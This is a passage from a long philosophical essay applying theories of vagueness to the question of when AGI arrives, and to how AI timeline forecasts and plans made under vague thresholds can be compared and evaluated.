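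Williamson explains this ignorance by how words get their meaning. The boundary of "AGI" depends on how everyone who uses the word is disposed to apply it, in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. If some of them had been slightly stricter, the boundary might have fallen a few minutes further along, and nobody would have noticed. So even someone who named the right minute would have been right by luck, without knowing it. Williamson therefore holds that knowledge needs a margin for error. A person can know that a system with a horizon of n minutes is not AGI only if a system with a horizon of n + 1 minutes is not AGI either. This principle is easy to confuse with the tolerance premise, which may be part of the premise's appeal.

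In return, epistemicists keep all of standard logic, including the principle that every statement is either true or false. Williamson (1997), *Précis of "Vagueness"*, lists simplicity, power and past success among the advantages of that logic.

But epistemicism is very hard to believe, as even its defenders admit. Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, compares the question of whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy with the question of whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full". People hesitate over the first because they lack information, but they hesitate over the second even when they can see how full the glass is. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, grants that the defences of epistemicism are resourceful but thinks philosophers should dismiss them as "merely tours de force".

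Another question is what could put the boundary in one place rather than another. If competent speakers are equally unwilling to call a system AGI and to deny that it is, their usage seems to give no reason for either answer. Williamson replies that truth and falsity are asymmetric, because a statement is false unless something makes it true. On his view, if usage is evenly balanced, the statement that the system is AGI is false. Philosophers still disagree about whether this reply works.

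For an epistemicist, "There was a first day of AGI" is true. Perhaps it was 8 May 2031, though no historian could ever show it. "AGI arrived between 2025 and 2040" is also true, and people can know it because both ends of the period are far from the hidden boundary.

### Supervaluationism: a boundary nobody has drawn

Fine argued in 1975 that a vague word has an incomplete meaning. His example is an invented word, "nice", which applies to numbers greater than 15 and doesn't apply to numbers less than 13. This rule doesn't cover 14, so no research into 14 could settle whether it is nice. Fine compares a vague sentence to an unfinished picture with notes in the margin for completing it.

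A *sharpening* of a vague word makes its meaning exact while keeping all its clear cases. One sharpening of "AGI" might put the line at a horizon of six months' work and another at two years' work, but none can put it at one minute. Supervaluationists call a sentence true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and neither if the sharpenings disagree.

Every sharpening draws a line somewhere, so the tolerance premise fails at some step on each one. Supervaluationists therefore count the premise as false. But the line falls in different places on different sharpenings, so no particular step is false on all of them. Every step seems true because nobody can point to one that isn't.

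This has a strange result for the invented history. "There was a first day of AGI" is true, because there is a first day on every sharpening, but no statement that names a particular date as the first day is true. "AGI had arrived by the end of 2030" is neither true nor false. "AGI arrived between 2025 and 2040" is true, because the arrival falls within those years on every sharpening.

Critics find the claim about the first day evasive, because people normally expect that if some day was the first, a particular day was. The supervaluationist says that there was a first day but denies that there was a sharp threshold. The theory also departs further from classical logic than it seems to. Williamson pointed out that once a language contains the word "definitely", supervaluationists have to give up some standard patterns of reasoning, including proof by contradiction. Fine has since changed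 his mind, and in work published in 2020 he denies that any single case is borderline in itself. On this view, someone who goes through a series step by step must suspend judgement somewhere, but there is no particular case on which they must suspend it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens this to the bubble in a spirit level, which can be moved but not removed.

### Why connected words need sharpening together

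Fine's best argument for sharpenings is useful even if one rejects his theory. He imagines a blob that is on the border between pink and red and is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and small" is neither true nor false, but "The blob is pink and red" is false, even though each half of it is just as doubtful. No way of making "pink" and "red" exact would make both apply to the blob. Fine calls such logical links between doubtful claims *penumbral connections*. Anyone making two connected words exact must therefore sharpen them together.

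Suppose that in the invented history the admissible dates for the arrival of AGI run from 2029 to 2033, and those for superintelligence run from 2032 to 2036. Someone who sharpened the two words separately could put AGI in 2033 and superintelligence in 2032, so that AI far more capable than people came before AI about as capable as people. No admissible sharpening of the pair allows this, so "AGI arrived no later than superintelligence" is true even though neither arrival has an exact date.

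Fine also considers several pretenders to a throne, each a borderline case of "rightful monarch". It is still false that all of them are the rightful monarch. Similarly, if three companies released borderline systems in successive months, each might have some claim to have built the first AGI, but it would be false that all three had.

### Degree theories: truth in small amounts

Degree theorists hold that a statement can be partly true. They assign each statement a number from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). As the horizon grows from six months to two years, the number for "This system is not AGI" falls gradually from 1 to 0.

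Those eighteen months of work come to 180,000 minutes. If the slide is even, each extra minute costs the statement 1/180,000 of its truth. In a widely used logic that goes back to Jan Łukasiewicz, a statement of the form "if A, then B" has this degree of truth:

min(1, 1 − a + b)

Here a and b are the degrees of truth of A and B. The conditional is wholly true if B is at least as true as A. Otherwise, its degree of truth is 1 minus the difference between a and b. Every step of the sorites argument is therefore at least 0.999994 true. On this account, the tolerance premise is so persuasive because it is very nearly true. But the small losses over 180,000 steps add up to 1, which takes the argument from a wholly true starting point to a wholly false conclusion.

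Degree theorists disagree about what is wrong with the sorites argument. If a valid argument only has to lead from wholly true premises to a wholly true conclusion, the sorites argument is valid but has a premise that is not wholly true. Machina proposed in 1976 that a valid argument's conclusion must be at least as true as its least true premise. By that standard the sorites argument is invalid, because its premises are almost wholly true and its conclusion is wholly false.

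Under the usual rule, "A and B" is as true as the less true of A and B. To find the first day of AGI, the theorist has to assess "AI is AGI today and was not yesterday" for each day. Early in the doubtful stretch the first half of this sentence is nearly false, and late in it the second half is. The sentence is truest in the middle, when both halves are about half true. So, oddly, "There was a first day of AGI" is only about half true. But "AGI arrived between 2025 and 2040" is wholly true, because "AI is AGI" was wholly false in 2025 and wholly true in 2040.

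Williamson uses a pair of identical heaps to object to the standard degree theory's rule for "and", and the same objection applies to software. Suppose two exact copies of a borderline model are running, one in Dublin and one in Oregon. Under the standard rule, if it is half true that each is AGI, it is also half true that the Dublin copy is AGI and the Oregon copy is not. That should be plainly false, since the copies are identical. Dorothy Edgington avoids the problem with degrees that preserve classical logic and do not follow the standard rule, so the objection does not apply to every degree theory.

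It is also unclear what the numbers mean, or why a system should be AGI to degree 0.62 and not 0.63. Jaggedness makes this harder. Fine doubted that degrees of truth make much sense for words such as "chair" and "game", which depend on several features at once. If one system is better at mathematics and another at running a shop, there may be no answer to which is more truly AGI, but giving each a degree would mean ranking one above the other or calling them equal.

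### Contextualism: a boundary that moves

Contextualists think the boundary of a vague word moves as people look for it, because which borderline cases the word covers depends on what they have just said, what they are comparing and what they care about. When someone compares two systems whose time horizons differ by one minute, they are so obviously alike that it would be perverse to call one AGI and not the other. So nobody ever finds the pair at which the tolerance premise fails. The premise is still false as a general claim, since people cannot keep one standard fixed and give the same answer all the way along the series.

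The philosopher Diana Raffman tested part of this idea with two psychologists. Their experiment confirmed her prediction that people who switch from "blue" to "green" partway along a series of coloured patches will keep saying "green" for a while if they turn round, even for patches they have just called blue. If people treat "AGI" the same way, someone who has followed every model release since 2022 will withhold the word from some models that someone working backwards from the models of 2040 would call AGI, even if neither is mistaken about what the models can do.

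The standard objection to contextualists is that they explain how people react to a sorites argument but not what is wrong with the argument itself, which exists whether or not anyone is working through it. Jason Stanley offers a version in which the vague word occurs only once: if this model is not AGI then that one isn't either, and if that one isn't then the next isn't either, and so on. There seems to be no second use of "AGI" whose meaning could shift. Raffman replies that a word used once can still be applied by two standards, as in "That elephant is big, and so is that flea".

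Contextualists disagree about the claim "There was a first day of AGI". Delia Graff Fara, who keeps standard logic, would accept it, but on her view which day was first depends on the speaker's interests, so the day shifts when someone tries to examine it. Scott Soames, who combines contextualism with a logic that has a middle value between true and false, would not call the claim true. Both can accept "AGI arrived between 2025 and 2040", because once everyone has agreed on a definition, changes of context affect only the doubtful cases, and all of those fall within that period.

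### The doubt has no sharp edges either

A sorites argument also works on the word "clearly". If AI is clearly not AGI today, one more day of progress will hardly make it doubtful. The borderline period therefore seems to have no first day that anyone could find, so AI's history can't be neatly divided into clearly not AGI, borderline, and clearly AGI. Philosophers call this *higher-order vagueness*. In an example of Fine's, Herbert is a borderline case of a bald man, and his friend James has a few hairs fewer. It may be unclear whether James is also a borderline case.

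The hikers have this problem from the first trace of haze. One says they have spent ten minutes unsure whether they are in the cloud, and another says five. They can't settle this any more than they can settle when they entered the cloud.

Higher-order vagueness is a problem for theories that replace a sharp line with a zone of borderline cases, because the edges of that zone are vague too. Using three truth-values replaces one sharp line with two. With infinitely many, there is still an exact point at which the truth-value of "This system is not AGI" first drops below 1. Supervaluationists have to say which sharpenings are admissible, and it is unclear whether a line at a horizon of five months would be one of them. Williamson argues that higher-order vagueness supports his own view, since if people can't always tell when they know something, they will be as uncertain about where their knowledge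 ends as they are about where the boundary is.

Some philosophers doubt that vagueness continues through every higher order, or that higher-order vagueness exists at all. Wright has argued that it is an illusion, and Raffman notes that people do not talk about borderline borderline cases. Defenders reply that people seldom say "I know that I know that I know" either, although it makes sense. According to Fine, intuitions run out after the second or third order. Williamson argued in 1999 that a sentence which is vague at the first two orders must be vague at every order, but *Can Vagueness Cut Out At Any Order?* finds his argument unpersuasive.

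It is possible to make a safe statement about dates without settling this. In the invented history, "AGI arrived between 2029 and 2033" is risky because those years only roughly mark the period of doubt. "AGI arrived between 2025 and 2040" is safe because it leaves a margin of several years at each end.

### Verdicts that all four theories share

Epistemicists, supervaluationists, degree theorists and contextualists give different answers about whether AGI had a first day. They also disagree about "AGI had arrived by the end of 2030". To an epistemicist it is true or false, though nobody can know which. A supervaluationist says it is neither, a degree theorist says it is partly true, and a contextualist says it depends on the conversation. But they agree about a good deal:

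- The sorites argument does not show that AGI never arrives.
- A 1990s chess program was not AGI, and a system that could do a century of any cognitive work would be.
- AGI arrived between 2025 and 2040, if AI clearly fell short at the start and clearly qualified by the end.
- If one model is AGI, so is another that can do everything the first can do and more.
- When AI improves by tiny steps, no investigation could establish the exact day on which it became AGI.

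Because of the last of these, it makes little practical difference whether an exact moment exists. An epistemicist historian and a supervaluationist historian would search the same archives, and neither would find an exact date. If a newspaper reported that AGI had arrived on 8 May 2031, both would say that the newspaper couldn't have known this.

On every theory, a large enough jump in ability would also give AGI a precise start date. Suppose that on Monday the best system in the world could finish only one-hour tasks, and on Tuesday a new one could finish a century's work of any kind. Tuesday would be the first day of AGI, even though the word would still be vague, because no system would have fallen in the doubtful region. How blurred the date is therefore depends on both how wide that region is and how fast AI crosses it. Newsroom America reports that in METR's original measurements,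 the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. At that pace, the imaginary series would cross the doubtful region, from a six-month horizon to a two-year one, in two doublings, or eight months. If each doubling took two years, the crossing would take four years.

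## Forecasting an event that has no exact date

Someone forecasting whether AGI will arrive by 2035 has to decide what probability to give a claim that may turn out to have no settled answer, because AI in 2035 might be in the borderline zone. Forecasting whether a flight will land by noon doesn't raise this problem, since anyone can check at noon whether the plane has landed.

### A worked example

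An invented example helps separate uncertainty caused by vagueness from other uncertainty in a forecast. Suppose a single scale measures capability and AI stands at 0 at the start of 2026. Everyone agrees that AI below 4 units is not AGI and that AI above 7 is, so the borderline zone runs from 4 to 7. A forecaster doesn't know how fast AI will improve and considers four constant rates equally likely.

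| Units gained per year | AI enters the zone | AI leaves the zone | Years in the zone | Capability at the start of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2042 | 2054 | 12 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 2034 | 2040 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 2030 | 2033 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 2028 | mid-2029 | 1.5 | 18 |

At the two faster speeds, AI has passed the borderline zone by the start of 2035, so the chance that it is clearly AGI by then is 50 per cent. At 0.5 units a year, it has reached 4.5, just inside the zone. This speed adds 25 percentage points, so the chance that AI is at least a borderline case is 75 per cent. At the slowest speed, it clearly falls short.

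### Believing a borderline claim

Philosophers disagree about how a forecaster should treat the 25 per cent chance that AI is borderline in 2035. Epistemicists have the simplest answer, because they think the forecaster just doesn't know where the line is. If the line is equally likely to be anywhere between 4 and 7 units, there is a one-in-six chance that a system at 4.5 units has passed it. A sixth of 25 is about 4, so the forecaster should give "AI will be AGI by 2035" a probability of 54 per cent.

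Hartry Field argued in 2000 that people should believe a vague claim only as strongly as they believe that it is determinately true. On his account, the forecaster should be 50 per cent confident that AI will be AGI by 2035 and 25 per cent confident that it will not. These add up to 75 per cent, whereas ordinary probabilities for a claim and its denial add up to 100. Field holds that the total should fall short of 100 when someone thinks a question may have no determinate answer.

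Nicholas J. J. Smith, a degree theorist, proposed in 2010 that a person's degree of belief in a claim should equal the degree of truth they expect it to have. If truth rises evenly across the zone, "This system is AGI" is one-sixth true at 4.5 units, and averaging over the four speeds gives 54 per cent, the same as the epistemicist's figure. But the epistemicist thinks there is a one-in-six chance that a system at 4.5 units is AGI, whereas Smith would say that the claim is certainly one-sixth true.

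Stephen Schiffer held, also in 2000, that vagueness calls for a separate kind of partial belief, which does not follow the rules of probability. Suppose that a model is halfway between clearly not AGI and clearly AGI, and that its maker is halfway between clearly not rich and clearly rich. Someone who treated these as unrelated coin tosses would be 25 per cent confident that the model is AGI and its maker is rich. Schiffer thinks that half-belief in each part can justify half-belief in the whole. His distinction fits the way people feel about borderline cases, since people who half-believe that a man is bald are not anxious to find out whether he is. But a forecast of AGI involves doubt about both the speed of progress and what counts as AGI, and it is hard to see how to combine two kinds of belief that follow different rules.

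J. Robert G. Williams holds that no single attitude to borderline cases is correct. In work on decisions published in 2014, he argued that people whose choice depends on an indeterminate matter may settle that matter arbitrarily, but must then stick to how they settled it. On this view, a forecaster in the example could put the line at 4 units and say 75 per cent, or put it at 7 and say 50. But a forecaster who had put the line at 4 could not move it to 7 in 2034 after noticing that the forecast was about to fail.

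Much of this disagreement can be restated as a question about how to settle a bet. Imagine a ticket that pays £1 if AI is AGI by 2035, and another that pays £1 if it isn't. If both tickets lose when AI is borderline, their fair prices are 50p and 25p, which are Field's numbers. If the first ticket pays out in proportion to truth, it is worth 54p, as Smith's account implies. If a judge has announced that the line is at 4 units, the first ticket is worth 75p. Although these philosophers weren't proposing betting rules, a forecaster who says how the bet would be settled doesn't need to know which of them is right.

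### Forecasting each sharpening

A forecaster can therefore pick the loosest and the strictest reasonable sharpenings of "AGI", forecast each one as an ordinary event, and report both results, as in "50 to 75 per cent by 2035, depending on where one draws the line". Each of the percentages above for AGI by 2035 falls within that range. Better evidence about AI could move either end or both, but the range is not a margin of error, because no evidence could show which point within it is the true probability of AGI.

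Dates work the same way. If the line is at 4 units, the four possible arrival dates are 2028, 2030, 2034 and 2042, and the median, halfway between the middle two, is 2032. If the line is at 7 units, the dates are mid-2029, 2033, 2040 and 2054, and the median is mid-2036.

The edges of the zone are also vague, but the answers for 2035 would still be 75 and 50 per cent if the lower edge were anywhere from just above 2.25 units to 4.5 and the upper edge anywhere from just above 4.5 to 9. With a smooth range of speeds instead of four, moving the edges would change the answers slightly.

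### Slow progress makes vagueness matter more

The length of the borderline zone in years is its width in capability divided by the speed of progress, so the example's 3-unit zone lasts eighteen months at the fastest speed and twelve years at the slowest.

The same arithmetic applies to a real forecast by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give it up. The simplest model in the update tracks how many times faster AI makes programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that this figure is now 2, that the amount by which it exceeds 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds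 to a figure of 20. On that trend, the figure reaches 20 in May 2028.

The group's fuller model puts the threshold at 32 times instead, which delays the arrival by only three and a half months. If each doubling took two years, the same change would delay it by about seventeen months. The difference between the two thresholds reflects uncertainty about the right value more than vagueness, but a vague threshold would make the date imprecise in the same way.

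Progress might also stop inside the zone. If governments halted AI development at 5.5 units, AI would remain a borderline case for as long as the halt lasted, and people might argue for decades about whether they were living with AGI.

In the worked example, ordinary uncertainty about speed affects the wait for AGI much more than vagueness about where the line falls. Moving the line from 4 units to 7 multiplies the wait by 1.75 at any speed, while going from the fastest speed to the slowest multiplies it by 8.

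### Ord's and Kokotajlo's distributions

The spread in published forecasts is wider still. In his March essay for Forethought, Ord gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, with a 10 per cent chance that it arrives in less than three years and a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than a century.

The essay also gives Kokotajlo's distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo saw only a 27 per cent chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 per cent interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. In July, Ord told 80,000 Hours that Kokotajlo had become more bullish and now gave a 10 per cent chance of arrival within nine months, an even chance within about four years and a 90 per cent chance within fourteen. The median had barely moved, and most of the change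 was at the upper end of the interval, which moved from after 2050 to 2040.

The latest version, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, is much more aggressive. They put the chance of such AI arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, which is roughly when a company would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their main reason was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to imply that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even under Kokotajlo's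 model, the most aggressive in the group, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4 per cent.

### How much of the spread could vagueness explain?

The far end of Ord's interval is about 33 times as distant as the near end. If "transformative AI" is as vague as "AGI" in the worked example, its strictest sharpening takes 1.75 times as long to satisfy as its loosest. Vagueness would then have widened Ord's interval the most if the loosest sharpening set the near end and the strictest set the far end. Even in that case, without the vagueness the far end would still be about 19 times as distant as the near end, for example 57 years away compared with 3.

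Vagueness could explain the whole interval only if AI that first became a borderline case in 2029 remained one until the 2120s. That is hard to believe unless progress stops, because AI at this threshold could take over the world and is doubling the pace of science. If progress is slow, vagueness could still blur the date by many years, but then transformative AI is probably a long way off anyway.

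Forecasters can disagree widely even when they share a definition. In August, Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder using one definition and one model, with their own settings. Their medians were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 respectively. Their 90 per cent dates were much further apart, at 2030, 2050 and 2070. The definition has some borderline cases, since a company could hesitate over firing its engineers, but such hesitation could hardly account for a forty-year gap.

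Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder has also changed, even though the definition hasn't. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and by August it was November 2027. Evidence about AI moved the date by two years, which is longer than AI takes to cross the whole borderline zone at the fastest speed in the worked example.

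In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly attribute much of the apparent disagreement among forecasts to differing definitions. In one survey, changing the definition moved the median forecast from 2047 to 2116. But they also found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

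### Ord's case for broad timelines

This matters for Ord's argument that everyone should have a broad distribution. One of his reasons is that informed people have long disagreed. Someone with a narrow range has to assume that informed people outside it are wrong, but when two equally good experts disagree, the other one is right about half the time. His other reason is that individual experts have wide distributions. Each of the 2023 forecasts Epoch AI collected has an 80 per cent interval at least 50 years wide.

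The first reason would fail if the experts disagreed only about words. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ord contrasts this with Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. These are different events, so one person could accept both dates. Ord's better comparison uses estimates that Erdil, Kokotajlo and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra made in 2023 of when AI would be able to replace 99 per cent of fully remote jobs. They answered the same question but gave very different medians, which is the kind of disagreement that supports a broad distribution.

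Experts who disagree may also have unequal track records. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, by a little. These results weaken the assumption that the other expert is right half the time, and they are a reason to shift a distribution earlier. They are a weaker reason to narrow it, because eighteen months of progress on tests doesn't show how much further AI has to go. Ord makes this point about METR's time horizons, arguing that even someone who could extend the trend perfectly would not know what length of task corresponds to AGI.

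Wiblin was uneasy about Ord's other reason. He suspected that forecasters such as Kokotajlo had worked much harder on the fast scenarios than on the slow ones, so the long tail might mean little more than "or it takes longer". He also wondered whether forecasters gave some probability to dates after 2040 because the technology could be that hard to develop, or because a war between the United States and China could destroy civilisation first.

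### When AI could arrive and when it will

Wiblin's second worry leads to a distinction between when people *could* build some kind of AI if they chose to and when they *will*. This distinction is unrelated to vagueness but can shift a date just as far. Ord thinks many forecasters are estimating when people could build it. If a moratorium came into force and 2040 passed without transformative AI, such a forecaster could say "we could have done it" and never have to admit a mistake.

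Ord thinks the "will" forecast is the one most people need. Wiblin replied that the "could" date is also useful, as a deadline for deciding whether to go ahead. Ord answered with the example of alignment researchers choosing between refining current methods and looking for fundamentally different ones. If a moratorium delays transformative AI until after 2035, the researchers have those extra years, even if companies could have built it sooner.

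The AI Futures Project's forecasts are explicitly "could" forecasts. Those of August assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, and those of November assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Ord's is a "will" forecast, and he thinks the possibility of a moratorium alone is a credible reason to give at least a 10 per cent chance that AGI does not arrive by 2040. The gap between his median of 2038 and the group's talk of 2027 therefore exaggerates their disagreement about the technology, even after allowing for Ord's higher bar. The November update also calls for an urgent pause in frontier AI development. Such a pause would delay AI's arrival without making the update's forecast wrong, because the forecast assumes no such slowdown.

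### Agreeing about the future and naming different years

Suppose two people both expect AI to gain 1 unit a year in the worked example. They agree about everything AI will be able to do and when, but if one draws the line at 4 units and the other at 7, the first will forecast 2030 and the second 2033.

Forecasters who share a definition can also give different dates because they pick different points on the same distribution. Someone citing the peak of Kokotajlo's March forecast would say 2028, and someone citing its median would say 2030. Ord thinks whole camps differ in this way. People who worry about short timelines say that AI could transform the world within a few years, while more conservative people say that it is more likely to take ten to twenty years than just a few. Both statements are true on Ord's own distribution.

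Forecasters can also seem to have changed their minds when they have forecast a different event. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* puts Kokotajlo's median at about 2050 in early 2020 and at 2030 that November. The earlier figure is a rough inference from a forecast of "high-level machine intelligence", while the later one was for the "point of no return". If the point of no return could come before high-level machine intelligence, some of that twenty-year drop may be due to the change of event.

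The order of the milestones sometimes shows whether two forecasts differ because of their definitions or because of how fast they expect AI to progress. A different definition can explain an earlier date for an easier milestone, but not for a harder one. In March, Ord reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had a median of 2032 for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a human does. By November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reported that Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. Superintelligence is the harder of the two on any ordinary reading, so Patel must have changed his view of how fast AI is progressing.

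To prevent these confusions, a forecaster has to say which event the forecast is about, what its loosest and strictest sharpenings are, and whether the probabilities are conditional on nobody intervening. Suppose the forecaster in the worked example also gives a 20 per cent chance, whatever the speed of progress, that governments will halt AI before it reaches 4 units and keep it halted until 2035. Each "will" probability is then four-fifths of the corresponding "could" probability. Instead of "a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2035", the forecaster could write: "By the start of 2035, there is a 40 per cent chance that AI will have passed 7 units and a 60 per cent chance that it will have passed 4. If nobody halts it, the chances are 50 and 75 per cent."

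## Why a vague concept can guide plans made from a distance

A forecast of "40 to 60 per cent, depending on where one draws the line" looks less useful than a single figure. But someone with a decision to make may find that 40 per cent and 60 per cent lead to the same choice, and then it makes no difference where the line goes. Ord's hikers are in this position while they are still in the valley. He tells their story without spelling out the general argument, which could run like this:

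1. A concept is useful for a decision if the cases it covers call for a different action from the cases it doesn't cover.
2. Vagueness makes the concept less useful for that decision only if the best action differs between its sharpenings.
3. Far from the boundary, the best action is the same on every sharpening.
4. So far from the boundary, vagueness costs the planner nothing.

People who reject supervaluationism can accept this too. Epistemicists, for example, think a vague concept has a sharp boundary that we can't locate. That boundary must match one of the concept's sharpenings, so an action that is best on every sharpening is best wherever the boundary is.

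### Ropes, cameras and a dictionary

The hikers have to decide in the valley whether to carry a rope. "Inside the cloud" could mean that they can see less than 100 metres ahead, or less than 10. In Ord's story visibility falls to 8 metres, so they enter the cloud and need the rope under either definition. If the threshold were 5 metres, they would never enter the cloud, and the phrase would give them no reason to bring a rope. But 5 metres isn't an admissible sharpening of the phrase, because everyone agrees that the hikers were inside the cloud at some point.

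The vagueness matters even less when deciding whether to pack cameras. The doubtful stretch at the top, from the last slight haze to clear air, lasts half an hour, and nobody would pack differently for a view that came half an hour later.

Premise 3 is too strong as it stands, though. If AI gains exactly 1 unit a year in the earlier example, AGI arrives in 2030 with the line at 4 units and in 2033 with the line at 7. Suppose a publisher in early 2026 is considering three dictionaries, which would take three, five and ten years to produce, and AGI would make any unfinished one worthless. The three-year dictionary is worth starting on both sharpenings, and the ten-year one on neither. The five-year dictionary would come out in early 2031, so it is worth starting if the line is at 7 units but not if it is at 4.

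The borderline zone is four years away for all three decisions, but its vagueness causes trouble only for the one whose deadline falls inside it. Distance usually helps, though not always, because early plans tend to involve coarse choices, such as whether to bring a rope.

The publisher should probably ask what would make a dictionary worthless. Perhaps people will stop buying dictionaries once free AI systems define words reliably, which could happen at 3 units, before anyone would speak of AGI. The publisher was using "AGI" as a proxy for this effect, and can forecast the effect directly when different sharpenings of "AGI" support different plans. Ord does much the same when he chooses his threshold by its consequences.

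### The five-year project

Ord's own example has far more room for error. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared short-term work with a project that takes five years to get going but then achieves ten times as much. Suppose that the long project is worthless if transformative AI arrives first, and that the short one is certain to finish in time. If p is the chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, the long project's expected value, counting the short one as 1, is

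10 × (1 − p)

Ord puts p at about 20 per cent, so the long project still has a value of 8. Wiblin remarked that even a 50 per cent "haircut", which would leave a value of 5, is small compared with the differences between projects. The two projects are equal in value only when p reaches 90 per cent.

Suppose two people disagree about how much AI must change the world before it counts as transformative. The chance of transformative AI within five years is 40 per cent on the looser definition and 10 per cent on the stricter one. The long project is then worth 6 on the looser definition and 9 on the stricter one, so both people should choose it and don't need to settle the definition first.

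More generally, a long project that would achieve M times as much as the short one breaks even when p is 1 − 1/M. Moving p between 10 and 40 per cent changes the choice only if M lies between about 1.1 and 1.7. Vagueness therefore matters for projects that were already nearly tied with their short-term alternatives.

Ord thinks values of M as high as 10 are not uncommon, because organisations and research fields grow. He and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have joined. Ten years ago, Ord had to ask Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found the field of AI governance, what the phrase meant. Governments now seek out the field's practitioners. But these examples were picked after they had succeeded, and M has to be an average that includes the many new organisations that fail for ordinary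 reasons.

In the interview, Wiblin read out a comment on Ord's essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which raises a more serious objection. Greenblatt agreed with much of the essay but thought that most people should still focus on short timelines, because fewer people are working on AI safety now, it is easier to plan for a world that resembles today's, and an early arrival is more dangerous. He also expected work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI took longer. He estimated a 50 per cent chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years.

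That probability alone would leave the long project at 5. The other points weaken the case for the long project more, because they raise the value of the short one. If they make work done now seven times as valuable, the long project's advantage shrinks from 10 to about 1.4 before discounting for p. It is then worth about 1.3 times the short project when p is 10 per cent and 0.9 times when p is 40 per cent, so the two people above would make different choices and have to settle their definition after all.

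Ord accepted most of this and said he had perhaps concentrated too much on the haircut. But he replied that Greenblatt's reasons do not apply to everyone. For example, someone with an even chance of reaching a senior post in AI policy by 2035 may have no short-term option nearly as good. In the essay for Forethought, he guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they take AI timelines into account. He therefore expects many of these choices to be close, though the tenfold project is one of the easy ones.

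He also warns against basing decisions on anticipated regret. An author whose book was at the printer's when transformative AI arrived would feel foolish, but the decision to write it could still have been right. Ord hesitated to write his own book, *The Precipice*, because he feared that AGI might be too close, and he now counts it among the best things he has done.

The margin for error shrinks as the forecast date approaches. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nothing slows AI down. If the chance stayed at one in three every year, it would reach 87 per cent over five years, and the tenfold project would be worth only 1.3 times the short one. A slightly looser definition of the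 threshold could then reverse the decision.

### Why not use exact words?

So far the argument shows only that vagueness can be harmless. A planner with an exact threshold would have packed the same rope, and would also have known what to do about the dictionary. This leaves open why people put up with vague words when they could define exact ones.

Since 1999, the economist Barton Lipman has been asking why language is vague. The full abstract of his paper *Why is Language Vague?* (Lipman, 2025) is "I don't know." The paper imagines two people who want the same thing. One observes something, such as a man's height, and sends the other a word. The other acts on the word without seeing the height. If the speaker uses "tall" for a fixed set of heights, the word is precise. Lipman represents vagueness as randomness, so that over some range of heights the speaker might or might not say "tall".

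He proves that such vagueness can never do better than precision. A speaker who randomises gets an average of the results of several fixed rules, and an average cannot be higher than the best of those results. The pair would do at least as well by always using the best rule.

In Lipman's example, a driver has to collect Mr X from an airport. The driver can see who is taller than whom, but not exact heights, and gets one guess. A speaker with only two words to describe Mr X does best to use one if Mr X is below the median height and the other if he is above it. The driver then approaches the shortest person or the tallest. If two other people are waiting and all heights in the range are equally common, this works 58 per cent of the time. If the speaker instead uses "tall" vaguely, with a probability that rises steadily from 0 at the bottom of the range to 1 at the top, the driver's best response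 is the same but works only 50 per cent of the time.

Lipman thinks something is missing from the model, not that people should give up vague words. Every known society uses them, and conversation would be harder without them. He shows that several obvious explanations for vagueness fail. Speakers' inability to judge heights exactly doesn't explain it, because the pair could agree on precise words for how tall someone looks. Nor does the need for "tall" to mean one thing for a newborn and another for a basketball player, because each could have its own exact cut-off.

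Others have suggested that people learn words from examples and so never find out where the cut-off is. Lipman replies that for a word like "tall", they could look up the cut-off in a dictionary and measure people's heights. He grants that the explanation is more appealing for qualities that are hard to quantify, and AGI is surely one of those.

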